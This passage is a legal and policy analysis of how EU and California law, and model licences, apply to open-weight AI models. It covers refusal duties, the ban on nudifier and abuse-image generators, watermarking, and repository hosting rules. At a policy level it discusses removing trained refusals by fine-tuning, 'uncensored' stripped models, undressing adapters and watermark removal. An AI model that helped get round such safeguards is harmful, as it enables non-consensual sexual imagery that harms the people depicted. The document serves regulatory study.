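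That duty is easier to enforce than a duty to refuse, because it falls on a large, identifiable company while the company still controls the model. The Commission can ask for the test results, and once the weights are out, anyone can repeat the tests on the same file, which is impossible with a closed model. For a large company, the maximum fine is the same as for breaking the marking rules. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but that would not reach the copies people already have.

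Article 55 covers only a small part of what people might want models to refuse. Systemic risk means large-scale harm, such as from help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, so writing a threatening letter would not normally count. Models such as Llama-3-8B also fall well below the computing threshold.

The rule is also weak against people who remove a large model's refusals and publish the result. Removing refusals takes far too little computing power to make them the model's provider under the Commission's one-third test, so they generally have no duties under Article 55, even though the original developer had to plan for the modified version.

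### Do refusals only need to stop ordinary users?

Trained refusals could still be worth having if most people never remove them. People who ask an unaltered model for something dangerous on impulse get a refusal, and many will stop there. Qi and colleagues accept that safeguards that fail against experts can still raise the average effort needed for misuse.

This argument assumes that ordinary users run unaltered models, but they can download a copy that someone else has already stripped of its safeguards. The popularity of the compressed FLUX.2 [dev] suggests that few people avoid unofficial sources, though its safeguards had not been removed. Download counts for stripped models would only roughly indicate the number of users, because one downloaded copy can serve everyone who uses a website.

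The size of the most capable open models gives some protection against their misuse. Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to account for most of it, because running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. An ordinary user could not run such a model on a home computer, but might use a copy with its refusals removed through someone else's website. Smaller models lack this protection, but they are also less able to help with the most serious crimes.

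The value of a refusal that stops only some people therefore depends on the harm. Threats and harassment do damage in proportion to how many people send them, so a refusal that stops three-quarters of those people prevents much of the damage. With a biological weapon, a single capable group could do most of the harm, and that group is the least likely to be stopped because it can train the refusal away.

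## Bans on systems that can produce illegal sexual images

Article 55 covers only the largest models and large-scale risks, so it does little about a program that undresses the person in a photograph. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has separately banned such programs, along with systems that generate child sexual abuse material. This ban is the closest thing in the Act to a refusal duty. A general image generator that could easily make these pictures may stay on the EU market only if its provider has adequate safeguards against them.

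### What the ban covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Only the face, voice or body has to be realistic, so the ban still applies if the scene is set on the moon, but not if the body is cartoonish. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, even if no victim is identifiable. Its only exception is for activity that national law permits, such as police work or testing whether a system complies.

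Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making illegal sexual images. An advertising agency that makes furniture pictures with a poorly safeguarded generator does not break the ban, even if a nude appears by accident.

Providers face two tests, and failing either is enough. Under the purpose test, a provider may not supply a system whose intended purpose is to make the material. The safeguard test covers all other systems. A provider fails it if three things are true:

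- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or functions.
- Getting that outcome requires no significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the outcome and correct any misuse that people observe or report.

The law firm Paul Weiss (2026) therefore warns that the ban extends beyond purpose-built "nudifier" apps to general image, video and audio generators. Many of these would easily meet the condition about foreseeable output. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that the watchdog AI Forensics found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3 per cent of the tools it audited had any moderation.

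The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, more than double the maximum for breaking the marking rules. The lower cap for small and medium-sized companies applies here too, but Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that companies in the next size category up do not get it for this ban. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined up to €140,000, compared with €60,000 for breaking the marking rules.

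### Which safeguards survive a download

In a recital, the European Parliament and Council give eight examples of safeguards that could satisfy the test. Most of them need an operator.

| Safeguard in the recital | Where it works | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Weights | Stays, but further training can teach the model what the developer left out |
| Refusal training | Weights | Stays until someone trains or edits it away |
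| Safe prompt design and output controls | Surrounding software | Depends on the program the user runs |
| Prompt guardrails at run time | Surrounding software | Depends on the program the user runs |
| Content classifiers and filters | Surrounding software | Depends on the program the user runs |
| Usage restrictions | Accounts and contract terms | Licence terms remain, but the developer cannot lock anyone out |
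| Abuse detection | The operator's view of requests | Gone, unless a new operator adds its own |
| Notice and action (a way to report misuse and have someone act on it) | The service or download page | The developer can replace its own files but not other people's copies |

The recital counts safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also allow for foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification. A developer who relies only on a filter in the accompanying code would have a weak defence, because the filter is easy to leave out. Suppressing the output in the weights gives a better defence, because undoing it usually takes further training or an edit to the weights.

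The recital is more lenient about what a provider must do after release. Corrective measures need only be reasonable given how the provider distributed the system, and its example is open-source releases. A developer of an open model could presumably publish a corrected version and take down the old one without having to recall existing copies.

Consent is a further difficulty because a photograph does not show whether the person in it agreed. The recital expects distributors of systems meant for making intimate pictures to use a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating the consent of the person depicted. A hosted service could attempt this with identity checks, but an offline program could not, because the user controls the program and could skip them. Developers of open models may therefore conclude that the only safe option is to make the weights bad at producing realistic nudity of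 any kind, which would also block lawful pictures. Alexandersson (2026) predicts this sort of over-blocking in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, on the website of the Swedish digital-rights group Femte juli, arguing that companies would rather censor a little too much than risk a huge fine.

### A general open image model

If a developer releases only the weights of a general image model that can edit photographs, it has a strong argument that the ban does not apply, because Article 5, like the marking duty, is about AI *systems*.

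A developer that also offers a program with a prompt box is the provider of a system and has to pass the safeguard test. As with marking, an open-source licence gives no exemption.

During the drafting, BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, supported expanding the list of prohibited practices but warned that the proposed ban could affect the legality of open-source general-purpose models. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German non-profit group, argued that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when third parties misuse or jailbreak a system that does not explicitly facilitate such images. The final text partly meets these concerns by excluding output that requires "significant technical modification".

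The Act does not define that phrase. Changing a setting is surely not significant, while retraining a model to restore what its developer suppressed probably is. The difficult case is a user who takes a few clicks to load an undressing adapter that somebody else trained. If that counts as insignificant, almost any popular open image model would fail this part of the test as soon as a stranger published such an adapter for it. It makes more sense to treat the model and adapter together as a different system, for which the original developer is not responsible.

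Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, similarly interprets the new rules to mean that someone who strips the safeguards from an open model is liable for the result as a separate new system. This liability is not explicit in the ban. It follows from the general definition of a provider, but only if the stripped model is a system and the person who altered it puts it on the market or into service.

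### An adapter trained to undress people

An adapter trained on before-and-after pictures of undressed people has an obvious purpose, but it is much less clear whether it is a "system", because it does nothing until someone combines it with a base model and a program to run them.

Alexandersson concludes that the maker of such an adapter is the provider of a prohibited system and that uploading the file where people in the EU can get it is illegal. Yet he also writes that the ban does not self-evidently cover distributing model weights. There are arguments for both positions. If authorities assess each file only on its own, people could avoid the ban by splitting a nudifier into a lawful base model, a neutral program and an adapter, none of which is a prohibited system. A court might well reject a reading that makes a ban on serious abuse so easy to avoid. But a penalty of up to €35 million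 needs clear wording, and the legislators wrote "system" in an Act that elsewhere has separate rules for models.

The way people share adapters makes the question harder still. Under the Act, placing a product on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A maker who sells an adapter or uses it to attract subscribers meets that definition, but a hobbyist who posts one anonymously for free may not. If the maker adds an online demonstration with an upload button, that removes most of the doubt about whether there is a system.

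The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the day it took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Like its other guidelines on the Act, they will not bind the courts.

In their October 2026 policy brief *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues recommended that the rules also cover the misuse of open-weight models, which suggests that they did not consider the existing wording sufficient.

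### An app and its private users

This difficulty does not arise when a company combines the model and the adapter in an app and offers it under its own name. The company is a provider, its app is meant to undress people in images, and general safeguards such as a prompt filter do not make the app legal. Unless the company can reliably establish that the people depicted have consented, it must withdraw the app from the EU market.

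A general photo editor built on the same base model, without the adapter, falls under the safeguard test. Even if the model came with no refusals, the editor's provider controls the software and can add prompt filters, check the output and ban abusive accounts. It therefore has little excuse for relying only on safeguards the developer built into the weights.

Article 5's ban on use applies only to a "deployer", so purely personal use falls outside it, just as it falls outside the labelling duty. Someone who generates nude pictures of people without their consent is a deployer if they do it for paying customers, but probably not if they do it out of spite or curiosity. Alexandersson writes that a private person who generates such a picture on a home computer directly breaches Article 5, but the text does not support this.

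Private users may still be committing a crime. Alexandersson lists unlawful breach of privacy, defamation and child pornography offences as possible crimes under Swedish law, and he too expects national criminal law to handle most private cases. The police will usually learn of a picture made at home only if the user shares it, the victim reports it or officers find it during an unrelated investigation.

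### Laws that target a tool's purpose

Some other laws apply only a purpose test. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, set out an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a tool for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The tool can be anything made or adapted for that use, including a program or information in electronic form. An adapter file made for that use fits the definition whether or not it counts as a system. Because possession is enough, the offence also covers a private individual who has downloaded the file and never shared it. It does not cover tools for undressing adults, but Stan reported in July 2026 that the UK planned its own ban on nudifiers by the end of the year.

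The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, is narrower. It prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse images or unlawful sexual deep fakes. A distributor who can point to a credible second use, such as trying on swimwear, has an obvious defence. The law covers AI systems, so it is also debatable whether it applies to adapters.

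A purpose test suits adapters, because the name, sample pictures and training data usually show what an adapter is for. It also means the developer of a general model doesn't have to guess how strangers will use it. The test works less well for general models, which can make the same pictures without an adapter, as the results from Hugging Face suggest. Someone who removes every refusal from a model and advertises it as "uncensored" could also claim to have had no sexual purpose.

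The EU's safeguard test can cover both of those cases if the product is a system. It requires authorities to judge whether a provider's safeguards were adequate, and there is little agreement about what counts as adequate for open models. It also puts a heavier burden on developers who publish their models, because they cannot use most of the safeguards listed in the recital. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* argues that people who deliberately remove safeguards should be liable. That is fair to developers, but it will achieve little when those people are anonymous.

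### The first days of enforcement

On the morning the ban took effect, nine of the ten most visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy, according to Mantzarlis (2026) in Indicator's *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*. The sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that the one site that appeared to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law.

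Mantzarlis and a colleague also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photograph without consent. No site rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main precaution seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent. This is hardly reliable proof, since the ban is meant to stop the same users who tick the box. The test could not show how the sites would treat a photograph of a real person. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either full visibility into how the sites process pictures or legal protection for testers who use real photographs donated for the purpose.

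At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. The developer of a closed model can cancel a nudifier's account, but a site that runs an open model on its own servers doesn't need an account, so authorities have to act against the site or the companies that keep it running. Mantzarlis found that the sites still relied on mainstream companies, including Cloudflare and Google.

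Using open models also affects which authority is responsible. The AI Office covers systems built on a model from the same corporate group and, since the amendment, systems that are part of a very large online platform. A small site that runs another company's open model fits neither category, so a national authority is responsible for it. Countries are at different stages of setting up these authorities. Germany gave the role to its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which Koever reports has received more than 40 new posts for its duties under the Act. Ireland's AI Office was five months old when the ban began. Austria had not named an authority, according to a press release from the Austrian Green party, Grüne (2026).

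That nine sites were still online on the first day is weak evidence that the ban will fail, since an authority has to identify an operator and hear its side before fining it. It does show that the operators did not expect enforcement soon enough to leave voluntarily. Many operators will be hard to find. Shultz and colleagues observe that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, while the EU's strictest platform rules apply only to the largest companies.

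The European Commission began with large companies, announcing in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* that it had sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It asked what they were doing to keep nudifier apps from spreading through their services. People usually find finished apps through app stores and search engines, but a person who assembles a nudifier at home needs a base model and an adapter, and none of the four services that received requests was a model repository.

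## Licence terms as a way to bind users

Developers publish most popular open models under a licence. It may apply even to private users at home, whom the AI Act's duties mostly do not reach, and it can include rules stricter than any statute, such as a ban on removing watermarks. Whether such a rule binds someone depends on what rights the developer has in the weights and how that person got them.

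### Permission and promise

A licence can bind people through copyright. Copying a protected work normally requires the owner's permission, which the owner can give subject to conditions. Someone who breaks a condition is copying without permission, so the owner can sue for infringement without proving that the person agreed to the licence. Open-source software licences work this way, and in 2008 a US appeals court held in Jacobsen v. Katzer that the terms of one were enforceable copyright conditions.

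A licence can also bind people through contract, but only if they agree to it. If Anna promises not to remove a watermark and then gives the file to Ben, her promise does not bind him.

Henderson and Lemley (2024) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that US courts enforce a licence term through copyright only if it is tied to the rights that copyright gives the owner, such as control over copying. Such a term is a condition, and any other term is an ordinary promise. "Keep this notice on every copy" is plainly a condition on copying, while "do not use this model to give medical advice" looks more like a promise about what the user does afterwards. A ban on harmful uses might therefore need a contract even if copyright protected the weights.

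### Whether copyright protects weights

Henderson and Lemley, a computer scientist and a law professor, think US copyright probably does not protect model weights. Copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office generally refuses to register pictures that an AI made from a prompt alone because it regards a prompt as similar to instructions for a commissioned artist. The same reasoning could apply to training, since developers choose the data and the method but an automatic process sets the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

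Copyright protects compiled software, which, like model weights, is a long string of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because compiled software is a translation of a program that a person wrote, while weights have no such original. Developers would also struggle to claim weights as a compilation of their training data, because they seldom own that data and gathering whatever the web offers takes little creativity. They would also be reluctant to argue that a model contains its training data, because authors who sue them for infringement make the same argument. Copyright probably protects the program that runs a model, but users can run the weights with another program.

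McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, also regards weights as functional rather than expressive, and so outside copyright's rules on derivative works. He argues that companies have nevertheless gained exclusive control over what their models learn. This argument fits companies that keep their weights private better than those that publish them.

Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024) argue in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* that weights, including fine-tuned ones, could be covered by the EU's separate database right, which protects investment and does not require creativity. That right is generally reserved for makers based in Europe, so Black Forest Labs might be able to claim it but an American developer could not. The paper also argues that weights can count as a copy or derivative of the works in the training data, in which case a developer might need permission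 from the works' copyright holders before licensing the weights.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that no court decision has settled the question. A developer that relies on copyright to enforce its terms therefore risks losing on that question.

### What a contract can do alone

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract and must therefore prove that the user agreed to the terms. This is easiest when the user must click "I accept" before downloading, as on the official pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion. But people regularly upload copies with the terms changed or missing, and Henderson and Lemley found a third-party site that offered Stable Diffusion without showing any terms. Chae and colleagues note that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a page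 merely links to when the user had no real notice of them.

Federal law may also override the contract. The US Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. Appeals courts disagree about when the Act displaces contract claims. In 1996 one court upheld the terms that came with a database because it considered a simple two-party contract not equivalent to copyright. In 2022 another rejected a claim by Genius, a song-lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was an attempt to control copying. A federal judge in California ruled similarly in 2024 against the social network X, which had tried to use its terms to stop a company collecting public posts.

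Henderson and Lemley expect courts to enforce a ban on harmful uses more readily than a ban on training rival models. A rule against impersonation, for example, protects privacy and reputation, which copyright law doesn't cover. A rule against removing a watermark is harder to classify. It protects the public from deception, but does so by restricting how people modify a model, and copyright law already covers the right to control modified versions.

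Anti-hacking laws are little help either. Henderson and Lemley consider a user who removes the filter from a downloaded image model and makes sexual pictures of real people. In their view, the user is misusing something they already have, and US hacking law punishes only access the owner did not allow.

### Three kinds of licence

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 were written for software. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software "without restriction", as long as copies keep the copyright and licence notice. Apache 2.0 gives similar permission in more detail, and requires people who pass the software on to include the licence, keep existing notices and state which files they changed.

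Behavioural-use licences forbid listed uses of a model. The best known are the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). The version that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 forbids using the model to give medical advice, and a later one forbids spreading verifiably false information to harm others. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The licence for BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research project, comes close to a labelling duty because it forbids users from publishing the model's text without disclosing that a machine wrote it.

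Company community licences are terms that a developer writes for its own models. Meta's licence for Llama incorporates an acceptable use policy that forbids, among other things, impersonating people without consent and presenting the model's output as human work. The terms also protect Meta's business. The Llama 2 licence banned using its output to improve rival language models, and the Llama 3.1 licence replaced that ban with a rule about the names of derivative models. The licence for FLUX.2 [dev], also a company community licence, requires filters or manual review.

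| Licence | Can it forbid uses? | Does it require marking? | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | No | No | It has no termination clause |
| Apache 2.0 | No | No | The copyright permission is "irrevocable" |
| RAIL family | Yes, and users must pass the restrictions on | BLOOM's version requires disclosure of machine-written text | Stable Diffusion's version calls the permission "irrevocable" but makes it subject to the terms |
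| Llama community licence | Yes, through the attached policy | No, but users may not present output as human work | Yes, if the user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model |

None of these licences requires a machine-readable mark. A developer could add that requirement to a behavioural-use or community licence in one sentence, but adding it to MIT or Apache 2.0 would create a different licence.

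Chae and colleagues found that 61.4 per cent of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had a permissive licence. Another 17.8 per cent had a custom licence with use restrictions, and 3.4 per cent were Google's Gemma models, which come with a separate use policy.

Some developers try to combine a permissive licence with restrictions. Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the sample, mostly use Apache 2.0. Alibaba also publishes a usage policy, but neither the licence nor the models' pages mention it. A user who has Apache's broad permission and has never seen the policy has a strong argument that it doesn't apply. Chae and colleagues think the licence would often override the policy anyway.

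### Why open source excludes restrictions on use

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not allow a licence to discriminate against fields of endeavour. A licence that forbids deep fakes or medical advice is therefore not open source, even if anyone can download the model for free. Copyleft licences such as the GPL require people who share modified versions to do so without extra restrictions, so someone who builds on GPL-licensed material cannot add RAIL's list of forbidden uses.

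Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for AI models. Their version would refer to "Model" and "Output" instead of source code, extend the permission beyond copyright to other rights, and attach an acceptable use policy. This would remove the contradiction between the licence and the policy, but the new licence would not meet the definition of open source.

EU law gives developers a reason to keep their licences unrestricted. A developer that bans deep fakes in its licence could lose the AI Act's exemption from some documentation duties, even though the ban serves one of the Act's aims.

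### California's 96-hour rule

California relies on licences more directly than the EU does. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), which covers only developers with more than a million monthly users, has three rules on licensing:

- A developer that licenses its system to someone else must require them by contract to maintain the system's capability to add the hidden disclosure.
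- If the developer knows that a licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer do this, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out.
- The licensee must then stop using the system.

The contract must protect the "capability" to add the disclosure, so a licensee that leaves the marking code in place but switches it off may not trigger revocation. The 96 hours begin only when the developer knows of the change, and these rules don't require it to check for changes. The rules cover only the hidden disclosure, not the visible label.

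The Act's $5,000 penalty applies to each day separately, so a developer that missed the deadline for a single licensee by 30 days could owe $150,000. Under the Act, a licensee that keeps using the system can be sued for an injunction and legal fees. A 2025 amendment made any "violator" liable for the $5,000 penalty, which might now include licensees, but the daily count still does not apply to them.

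### An MIT release in California

If a developer large enough to be covered publishes an image model under the MIT licence, with a watermark in the accompanying code, it appears to break the first rule on the day of release, because the licence has no term about keeping the watermark. The MIT text grants permission to anyone who obtains a copy, so the developer would have only a weak argument that publishing a model for everyone is not the same as licensing it to a third party.

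The developer could require people to accept a separate agreement before downloading the model. This would bind those who accept it, but the MIT licence allows them to pass the model on to others who never see the agreement.

Suppose a company removes the watermark and announces this on its website. The developer has 96 hours to revoke the company's licence, but the MIT licence has no termination clause and allows modification, so the company has not breached it. The company can argue that its permission still stands. That argument would be stronger under Apache 2.0, which describes its copyright licence as irrevocable.

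The statute might be enforceable even if the licence is not. The duty to stop using the system comes from the Act itself, so the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce it without proving that copyright protects the weights. But the duty begins only when the developer has revoked the licence. A licensee could argue that an irrevocable licence cannot be revoked, and it is uncertain how a court would rule. A large developer that wants to comply would therefore be safer with a licence it can terminate than with the irrevocable kind that most popular open models use.

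### A community licence and an unknown downloader

A community licence fits the California rule much better. The developer adds a clause that requires users to keep the watermark working, and everyone who downloads the model from the official page clicks to accept it. If the developer learns that a company has removed the watermark, it sends a termination notice within 96 hours. Both the licence and the Act then require the company to stop using the model. If the company refuses, the Attorney General can identify it and sue.

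The rule works much less well if the person who removes the watermark is anonymous. Suppose an account with a made-up name posts an unmarked copy and 50,000 people download it. Once the developer learns of this, it has to revoke the licence of someone it cannot identify. Messaging the account and publishing a notice may be enough for the developer to avoid a penalty, but neither makes the person stop, and the state has nobody to take to court.

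A bigger gap concerns the 50,000 people who downloaded the unmarked copy. The Act requires a developer to revoke the licence of a licensee that *modified* the system, and these people modified nothing. Many of them also never accepted the developer's terms, so they may not be licensees. The developer could try to enforce its own licence against them, but it would face the same doubts about copyright and agreement. Removing the file from the site that hosts it would be more effective, but the site would have to do that.

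A developer may not know how many licensees it has. Someone may have downloaded the model from the official page with a throwaway email address, removed the watermark on a home computer and told nobody. The 96 hours never begin because the developer doesn't know about the removal, so the developer complies with the Act while the user goes on making unmarked pictures.

### Advice instead of a prohibition in the EU Code

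The EU's voluntary Code on marking is much less demanding. Bontcheva and colleagues ask signatories to ban the removal of metadata marks, with exceptions for purposes such as research and security audits. Signatories need not impose this ban for systems and models under free and open-source licences. They need only alert users in the documentation that leaving the marks in place is good practice. The Code presents this as a way to respect the open-source nature of the licence.

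The developer of the MIT model could therefore follow this part of the Code by adding a sentence to the model's page. It would not have to identify users or revoke anything, and the Code does not make it responsible if users ignore the advice. The prohibition covers only metadata, whereas the first draft recommended terms against altering or removing watermarks, according to JD Supra's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released*.

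The Code's approach is more realistic about what a licence can do, and it doesn't push developers away from open-source licences. But advice on a web page will influence only people who read it and are willing to follow it. California's rule at least gives the state a legal basis to act against a known company that disables the mark.

### Terms that disappear downstream

A licence can influence only people who know about it, and its terms often disappear as datasets and models are reused. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model trained on it and then to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. They sorted the licences into categories and checked whether each category was kept at the next step.

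When a model had an AI-specific licence, a category that includes OpenRAIL and Llama's, applications using it kept that kind of licence in only 4.2 per cent of cases and had a permissive licence instead in 77.9 per cent. Permissive licences were kept through the whole chain 95.1 per cent of the time. The code-writing model StarCoder has a licence with use restrictions, but only 7 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence kept one of that kind. An earlier study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), found that only 0.4 per cent of downstream repositories kept an AI-specific licence, compared with 91.9 per cent for permissive ones.

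Jewitt and colleagues compared labels, so their figures do not mean that more than nine in ten developers broke the law. An application's label usually describes the developer's own code. If an application with an MIT label fetches StarCoder from its official page when it runs, the model's own licence still applies. But the figures show that someone who looks only at the application will rarely learn that the model has restrictions. This is a serious problem for contract terms, which bind only people who had notice of them.

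The sample is also limited to models that declare their training data, about 7 per cent of those on Hugging Face, and most of the models in it are popular. The rate could be better or worse among obscure models. But people who copy and modify models have no obvious reason to treat licences more carefully than the developers of popular software do.

### Attempts at enforcement

In late 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its restrictions on harmful use, despite clear evidence of misuse. For example, the licences for Stable Diffusion and similar models would generally forbid sexual images made without consent, but many people used the models to make them. Cost does not explain the lack of lawsuits, since some of the developers are among the world's largest companies.

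Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers have reasons not to test their licence terms in court. Developers train their models on material from other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, so they would not be sympathetic claimants. A win might also strengthen the case against their own data collection, and a loss might show other users that the terms are unenforceable.

The closest thing to enforcement came in 2023, when Meta tried to have unofficial copies of its first Llama model taken down. It sent hosting sites requests under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which lets copyright owners ask for the removal of infringing files. Meta eventually gave up as copies spread and some recipients contested the requests. Meta was trying to stop people from sharing the model at all, so the episode is weak evidence about enforcing use restrictions, but it does show how hard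 it is to recall weights, even for a large company.

Public authorities have had more success finding a legal basis. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The case relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so the city did not have to prove who owned the weights or whether the operators had accepted a licence.

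Companies that host their own models can enforce terms without going to court. When a developer used OpenAI's model to build a chatbot that imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips, OpenAI closed the developer's account. Companies cannot do this with open models, because people can run them without an account.

### The case against relying on licences

Henderson and Lemley conclude that use restrictions in open-weight licences are probably unenforceable in many cases. They see some benefit in this, because companies could use enforceable terms to block competitors and researchers, and a blanket ban on medical uses may itself do harm. They also expect companies to enforce terms that protect their business before those that protect the public. They would prefer legislatures to forbid harmful uses directly, and in the 2025 version of their article they still warn policymakers not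 to assume that such terms are enforceable until a court has tested them.

They accept that courts might enforce some terms. A court that gives contracts wide scope could enforce a narrow rule against impersonation that a user accepted with a click. Private terms can also forbid some kinds of hateful or false speech that the US Constitution prevents the government from banning.

Jewitt and colleagues point out that courts do enforce software licences. A court in Milan, for example, held that a company had lost its permission by breaking the terms of a permissive licence, so its commercial distribution was an infringement. But the ruling offers limited support to model developers, because it concerned software, which copyright clearly protects.

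Chae and colleagues accept that violations are hard to detect and that a developer may struggle to sue across borders, but they argue that licences can work without many lawsuits. Hosting sites could require people to accept the terms and acknowledge the risks before downloading a model, let users report violations, and rank well-documented models higher in search results. These measures would probably influence companies, which employ lawyers and have reputations to protect, more than anonymous uploaders. For repeated misuse, Chae and colleagues suggest that the hosting site restrict or remove the model, which it can do whether or not anyone owns the weights.

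## Duties on the sites that distribute weights

From 1 January 2027, California will prohibit sites that offer model weights for download in the state from knowingly offering a generative system that does not mark its output. Model repositories will therefore have to remove such systems once they know about them. The ban applies only to downloads, so it will affect almost only open models.

### California's hosting ban

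The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), which amended the state's AI Transparency Act, defines hosting platforms to include websites and apps that offer downloads of a generative system's source code or weights, whether or not anyone pays. The definition is missing the word "of", and its phrase "by a resident of the state" could describe either the person downloading or the maker of the system. Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) adopts the natural reading, that the definition covers any site from which a Californian can download the files. There is no minimum size, so a university's download page counts as well as Hugging Face.

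A hosting platform may not "knowingly make available a GenAI system that does not place disclosures" under section 22757.3, which requires hidden disclosures in images, video and audio.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation plus the plaintiff's legal costs. The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue, but private individuals cannot, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Each day counts as a separate violation for developers, large online platforms and camera makers, but the Act does not list hosting platforms among them. A developer in breach for a year could owe about $1.8 million, while a site that left one unmarked model up for the same year might owe $5,000. The Act does not define a single violation by a host. A host would owe $5 million for 1,000 unmarked models if each model counts, or for 1,000 downloads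 of one unmarked model if each download counts.

According to the California Legislature's analysis of July 2025, an earlier draft was broader, covering any website that made a generative system available for use, and did not require the site to act knowingly. It also banned tools designed mainly to remove hidden disclosures. The final bill limited the hosting rule to downloads, added a knowledge requirement and dropped the ban on removal tools. Under this Act, a site may therefore offer a program that strips marks from pictures, but may not knowingly offer an image model that never adds them.

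At first the hosting ban looked likely to affect few models, because the marking duty covered only developers with more than a million monthly users. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a blog post from August 2026, estimated that there were perhaps a dozen such developers. The threshold lasted less than two months, until California enacted SB 1000 on 30 September 2026 with immediate effect. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), the marking duty now applies to anyone who creates, codes or otherwise produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in the state. The firm that places sofas in customers' photographs would have to mark its pictures even if it had only one customer in California.

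SB 1000 also removed the duty to offer a visible label and relaxed the rule on licences. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that a developer that learns of a breach by an identifiable licensee now has 72 hours to either end the licence or send a notice, so it no longer has to revoke a licence that may be irrevocable. GitHub, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs and Mozilla had campaigned together on this point.

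The hosting ban did not change, but removing the threshold greatly expanded its effect. It now potentially covers every publicly available image, video and audio model, including one that a student has fine-tuned.

### What "knowingly" demands of a repository

The Act does not define "knowingly". California's Penal Code uses the word to mean knowledge of the facts, which does not require knowing that the act is unlawful. The Penal Code does not govern this Act, but a court might borrow its definition. A repository would then break the ban by offering a particular model that it knew left its pictures unmarked, even if its lawyers thought the model was legal. Knowing only that many models on the site leave their pictures unmarked would probably not be enough, because the ban concerns making a particular system available.

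Hugging Face has well over a million models and cannot learn much about marking from their pages, which often don't mention it. But if a researcher downloaded an image model, ran it with the code on its page, found no disclosure in 100 pictures and sent the results to the site, the site would find it hard to deny knowing about that file. It might also learn something about hundreds of other files from the complaint, since a compressed copy behaves almost exactly like the original and Hugging Face's pages link many derivatives to their base model. A cautious court would still want evidence about each file, because someone who modified the model may have added marking code.

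The repository could run the tests itself. A small image model makes a picture in about nine seconds on a mid-range graphics card, so making one picture with each of 100,000 models would take about 250 hours, plus loading time. A large company could afford that. But the word "knowingly", which protects small sites from an impossible task, also gives large ones a reason not to test. A site has to remove every model that fails its tests, but if it never tests, it can truthfully say that it didn't know. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, though usually only when someone strongly suspected the truth and avoided confirming it.

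*SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* predicts that lawyers will prefer blunt measures, such as an automatic filter, a block on Californian visitors or a rule that uploaders must attest that their weights comply. An attestation would help the site show that it did not know about a breach, but an anonymous uploader risks little by making a false one. Blocking a whole jurisdiction is realistic, since Civitai, a repository that specialises in image models and adapters, blocked visitors from the UK in July 2025 because of the duties in the UK's Online Safety Act.

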